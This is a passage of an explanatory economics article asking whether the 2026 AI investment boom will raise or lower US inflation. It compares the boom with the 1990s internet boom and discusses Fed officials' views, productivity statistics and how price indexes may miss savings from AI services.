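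| 1996 | 5.25% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| 1997 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 1998 | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1999 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% |

But the Fed did not respond to the boom by cutting rates. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed said in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) that Greenspan saw higher productivity as a reason to hold off on raising rates, not as a reason to cut them. The cuts of late 1998 followed a financial crisis abroad. Starting in mid-1999, the Fed raised its rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, complains in the same story that Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remember Greenspan's policy in 1995–96 but forget his policy in 1999–2000.

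Market Realist reports that Warsh himself referred to 1993–94, an even odder example because the Fed doubled its rate from 3 to 6 percent between February 1994 and February 1995.

At the end of 1997 the Fed's rate was also high relative to inflation, about 3 percentage points above that year's CPI inflation. In October 2026 the rate was about 3.9 percent and total PCE inflation was 3.8 percent. CPI and PCE inflation differ, but by far too little to account for the difference between the two periods. If the Fed followed Greenspan's policy in 2026, it would have to raise rates a lot.

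Productivity was only one reason inflation was low in the 1990s. Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025) attributes part of the low inflation to globalisation and demography, both of which have since reversed. Oil was also very cheap in 1998. In 2026 the United States had higher tariffs and an oil shock instead.

For goods prices, the most important difference between the AI boom and the internet boom is probably the price of computers. Computers became cheaper throughout the internet boom, even as businesses rushed to buy them, because chipmakers kept producing better chips at lower cost. The AI boom has made computers more expensive because memory chips are in short supply, so it can't lower goods inflation the way the internet boom did.

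### Why would inflation rise before it falls?

A company starts paying for a data centre when it orders the chips and hires the builders. The data centre can't help anyone produce more until it is running and its customers have worked out how to use it. In the meantime, shareholders who expect large profits may be richer and spending more.

This example covers two periods of a few years each, and its numbers are invented and deliberately large. Inflation is 2 percent when total spending equals what the economy can produce at normal cost. Each unit of spending above that level raises inflation by half a percentage point, and each unit below it lowers inflation by the same amount.

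| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| What the economy can produce | 100 | 104 |
| Ordinary spending | 100 | 100 |
| AI investment | 2 | 2 |
| Extra spending by shareholders | 1 | 1 |
| Total spending | 103 | 103 |
| Spending minus capacity | +3 | −1 |
| Inflation | 3.5% | 1.5% |

AI raises inflation in the first period and lowers it in the second, but not by enough to offset the earlier rise. Prices are 5.1 percent higher after the two periods, compared with 4 percent if inflation had been 2 percent in both.

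The second period could also turn out worse, because higher productivity lowers inflation only while spending rises less than output. The 4 extra units of output become someone's income, as wages or profits. If people spend all of it, ordinary spending rises to 104 and total spending to 107. Spending again exceeds output by 3 units, and inflation stays at 3.5 percent.

Goolsbee's own argument depends on whether people expect the gains, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). If the gains are a surprise, as in 1995, nobody spends them in advance. In the example, spending in the first period would then be 100 and inflation 2 percent, and inflation would fall once capacity grew. If everyone expects the gains, as in 1999, people spend before the gains arrive and the Fed may need to raise rates. With AI shares driving the stock market and hyperscalers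 planning to spend over $700 billion in a year, 2026 looks much more like 1999.

The same expectations can raise the neutral rate. Fed governor Michael Barr argued that companies will borrow to invest in AI, while families who expect higher wages will save less and borrow more. Both push interest rates up. "The AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates," he concluded, according to Fine Day Radio.

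The part about families is doubtful. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed told Horwich that few people connect a richer future economy with being richer themselves. The saving rate is near a historic low, but that may be because wealthy households are spending their stock market gains. The richest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of the shares and share funds that Americans hold.

The example also leaves out McKay's concern that the gains may not come where supply is short. An AI model can help a programmer or a lawyer work faster, but he doesn't see it making a data centre easier to build. Cheaper legal work would lower average inflation without increasing the supply of electricians or memory chips.

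### Is AI already raising productivity?

American productivity growth has been good but not spectacular. The table covers businesses outside farming and uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, some of them as reported by CME Group, an exchange operator, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Previous business cycle, from late 2007 | 1.5% a year |
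| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% a year |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6%, annualised |

Quarterly productivity growth varies widely, so the 3.6 percent in the last row is weak evidence of a boom. The annualised rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8 percent in the fourth. The 12-month figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* is a better guide. It matches the average since 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

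Growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or the year to autumn 2026, even though more firms adopted AI over that time. This suggests AI is not the main cause. AI could still be contributing, for example by making up for another source of growth that has weakened, but the totals don't show it.

The totals are themselves uncertain. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters of 2024 and 2025. Its output estimates did not change, so measured productivity rose. This is largely why average productivity growth since 2019 was revised from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, an increase equal to a third of the improvement on the previous cycle.

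Output per hour can also rise because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, linked the 2025 gains to strong output with few added hours while policy was uncertain. Horwich points to a San Francisco Fed measure that is meant to remove such effects and has been trending down since 2024.

Economists would expect to see productivity gains from AI first in the industries that use it most. In information services, which include software, Horwich found a jump in output per worker in 2023, then four quarters of decline, then a recovery through 2025 that was within the normal range. The sector produces about 6 percent of GDP, so even if its annual productivity growth rose by 5 percentage points, growth in the whole economy would rise by only about 0.3 points.

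Warsh said in August that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens, the units in which customers buy access to AI models, at a rate of over $100 billion a year. That was more than six times the rate a year earlier, but only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of the customers are abroad. To raise US output by 1 percent, customers in the US would have to gain roughly $300 billion a year more than they pay. They may reach that level if sales keep growing this fast, but if they already had, the effect would probably be clear in the statistics.

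The best evidence that AI can lower inflation is from Europe. Horwich reports that researchers there found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. We would expect this if Warsh is right, but prices may already have been rising slowly in the industries that adopted AI early.

For higher productivity to lower inflation, companies also have to pass the savings on to customers. In the third quarter of 2026 the labour cost per unit of output fell at an annualised rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), yet core inflation was above 3 percent in September. Other costs, such as tariffs and energy, explain some of the difference, and profits may too. Warsh noted in August that large listed companies' profits had grown by more than 20 percent in a year and that margins were high.

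Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of just 0.3 percent in the same quarter, and unit labour costs rose by 2.7 percent. There was therefore little sign of relief for goods prices from American factories.

### When might the gains arrive?

New technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work for a year to set up AI tools and retrain everyone else. Sales fall by 5 percent and hours stay the same, so output per hour falls by 5 percent. The setup and training are valuable, but official statistics barely count them as output. If the tools work, productivity later rises above its old level. Economists call this fall and rise a J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

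McKay says electricity and computers took decades to change how firms produced things. AI is spreading faster. In *AI and the Economy* (2025), Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, cited figures in which AI use at work rose from 30.1 to 45.9 percent, and evidence that AI makes individual workers more productive. Firms still have to reorganise before faster work leads to lower prices. McKay's colleague Cristina Arellano thinks gains over the next five years could lower inflation.

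Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect gains from AI in most sectors around the middle of 2028. At the start of 2026 they had expected them sooner, Axios reports. Because the forecast has moved later, it's reasonable to add some time to it.

Fed officials mostly gave no date. In June, "some" participants said AI would eventually lower production costs and inflation, but that this would probably take time. That was fewer than the "most" who worried about strong demand. In his speech of 13 November, *New technology, old questions* (2026), Jefferson called both the size and the timing of the gains uncertain, according to EconoTimes. Six days later, he described AI as a shock that affects demand and supply at different times, with lower prices possible only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

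Lisa Cook warned in May about the costs, which she considered already visible in prices. Companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans, so much of the spending was still to come and the first period in the example was far from over.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said it would be risky to count on future productivity to solve today's inflation when setting interest rates. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was more hopeful and saw "green shoots", but companies were telling her they hadn't seen productivity gains yet.

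Warsh's best reply is that such evidence always comes late. He said at Jackson Hole that the Fed observes only activity and has to infer how much the economy could supply. But inflation helps it do so. When output grows quickly and inflation falls, supply is probably growing faster than demand, as in 1997 and 1998. In 2026, however, inflation rose as output grew. McKay thinks AI has so far raised demand more than capacity. The Fed could change course if inflation came in below its forecasts while growth stayed strong.

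### Could the price indexes be missing cheaper AI services?

AI may already be saving people money in ways that a price index doesn't record. Someone who used to pay an adviser $200 to prepare a tax return might now do it with a $20 chatbot subscription. The index still tracks the adviser's unchanged fee, so it misses the $180 saving. Free chatbots are even harder to capture because nobody pays for them. Missing these savings is a separate problem from the difficulty of adjusting software prices for better quality, but both would make measured inflation too high.

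American consumers spend a little over $20 trillion a year, so to lower true inflation by half a percentage point, these savings from AI would have to exceed $100 billion in the first year, with a further $100 billion in each year after that. Price indexes also missed some of the benefit of search engines, free maps and smartphones. As with software quality, the gap between measured and true inflation could explain the recent rise in inflation only if it has widened.

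When businesses use AI to cut costs, price indexes should capture any savings they pass on to customers. Programming is one of the jobs that AI has changed most, yet software hasn't become cheaper to buy. This is partly because hardware has become more expensive, which may have offset a fall in the cost of programming.

The price of AI services could fall a long way. At Jackson Hole, Warsh asked whether the price of older models' tokens would fall to the cost of supplying one more token, while customers paid growing sums for the best models. That cost can't fall as fast while computing equipment is scarce.

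AI might also help firms charge more. Piero Cipollone of the European Central Bank has warned that pricing software can estimate what each customer is willing to pay, and that it learns to keep prices above the competitive level. Horwich notes that this would mainly raise prices once. But firms that can change prices instantly would pass on the costs of the next tariff or chip shortage sooner.
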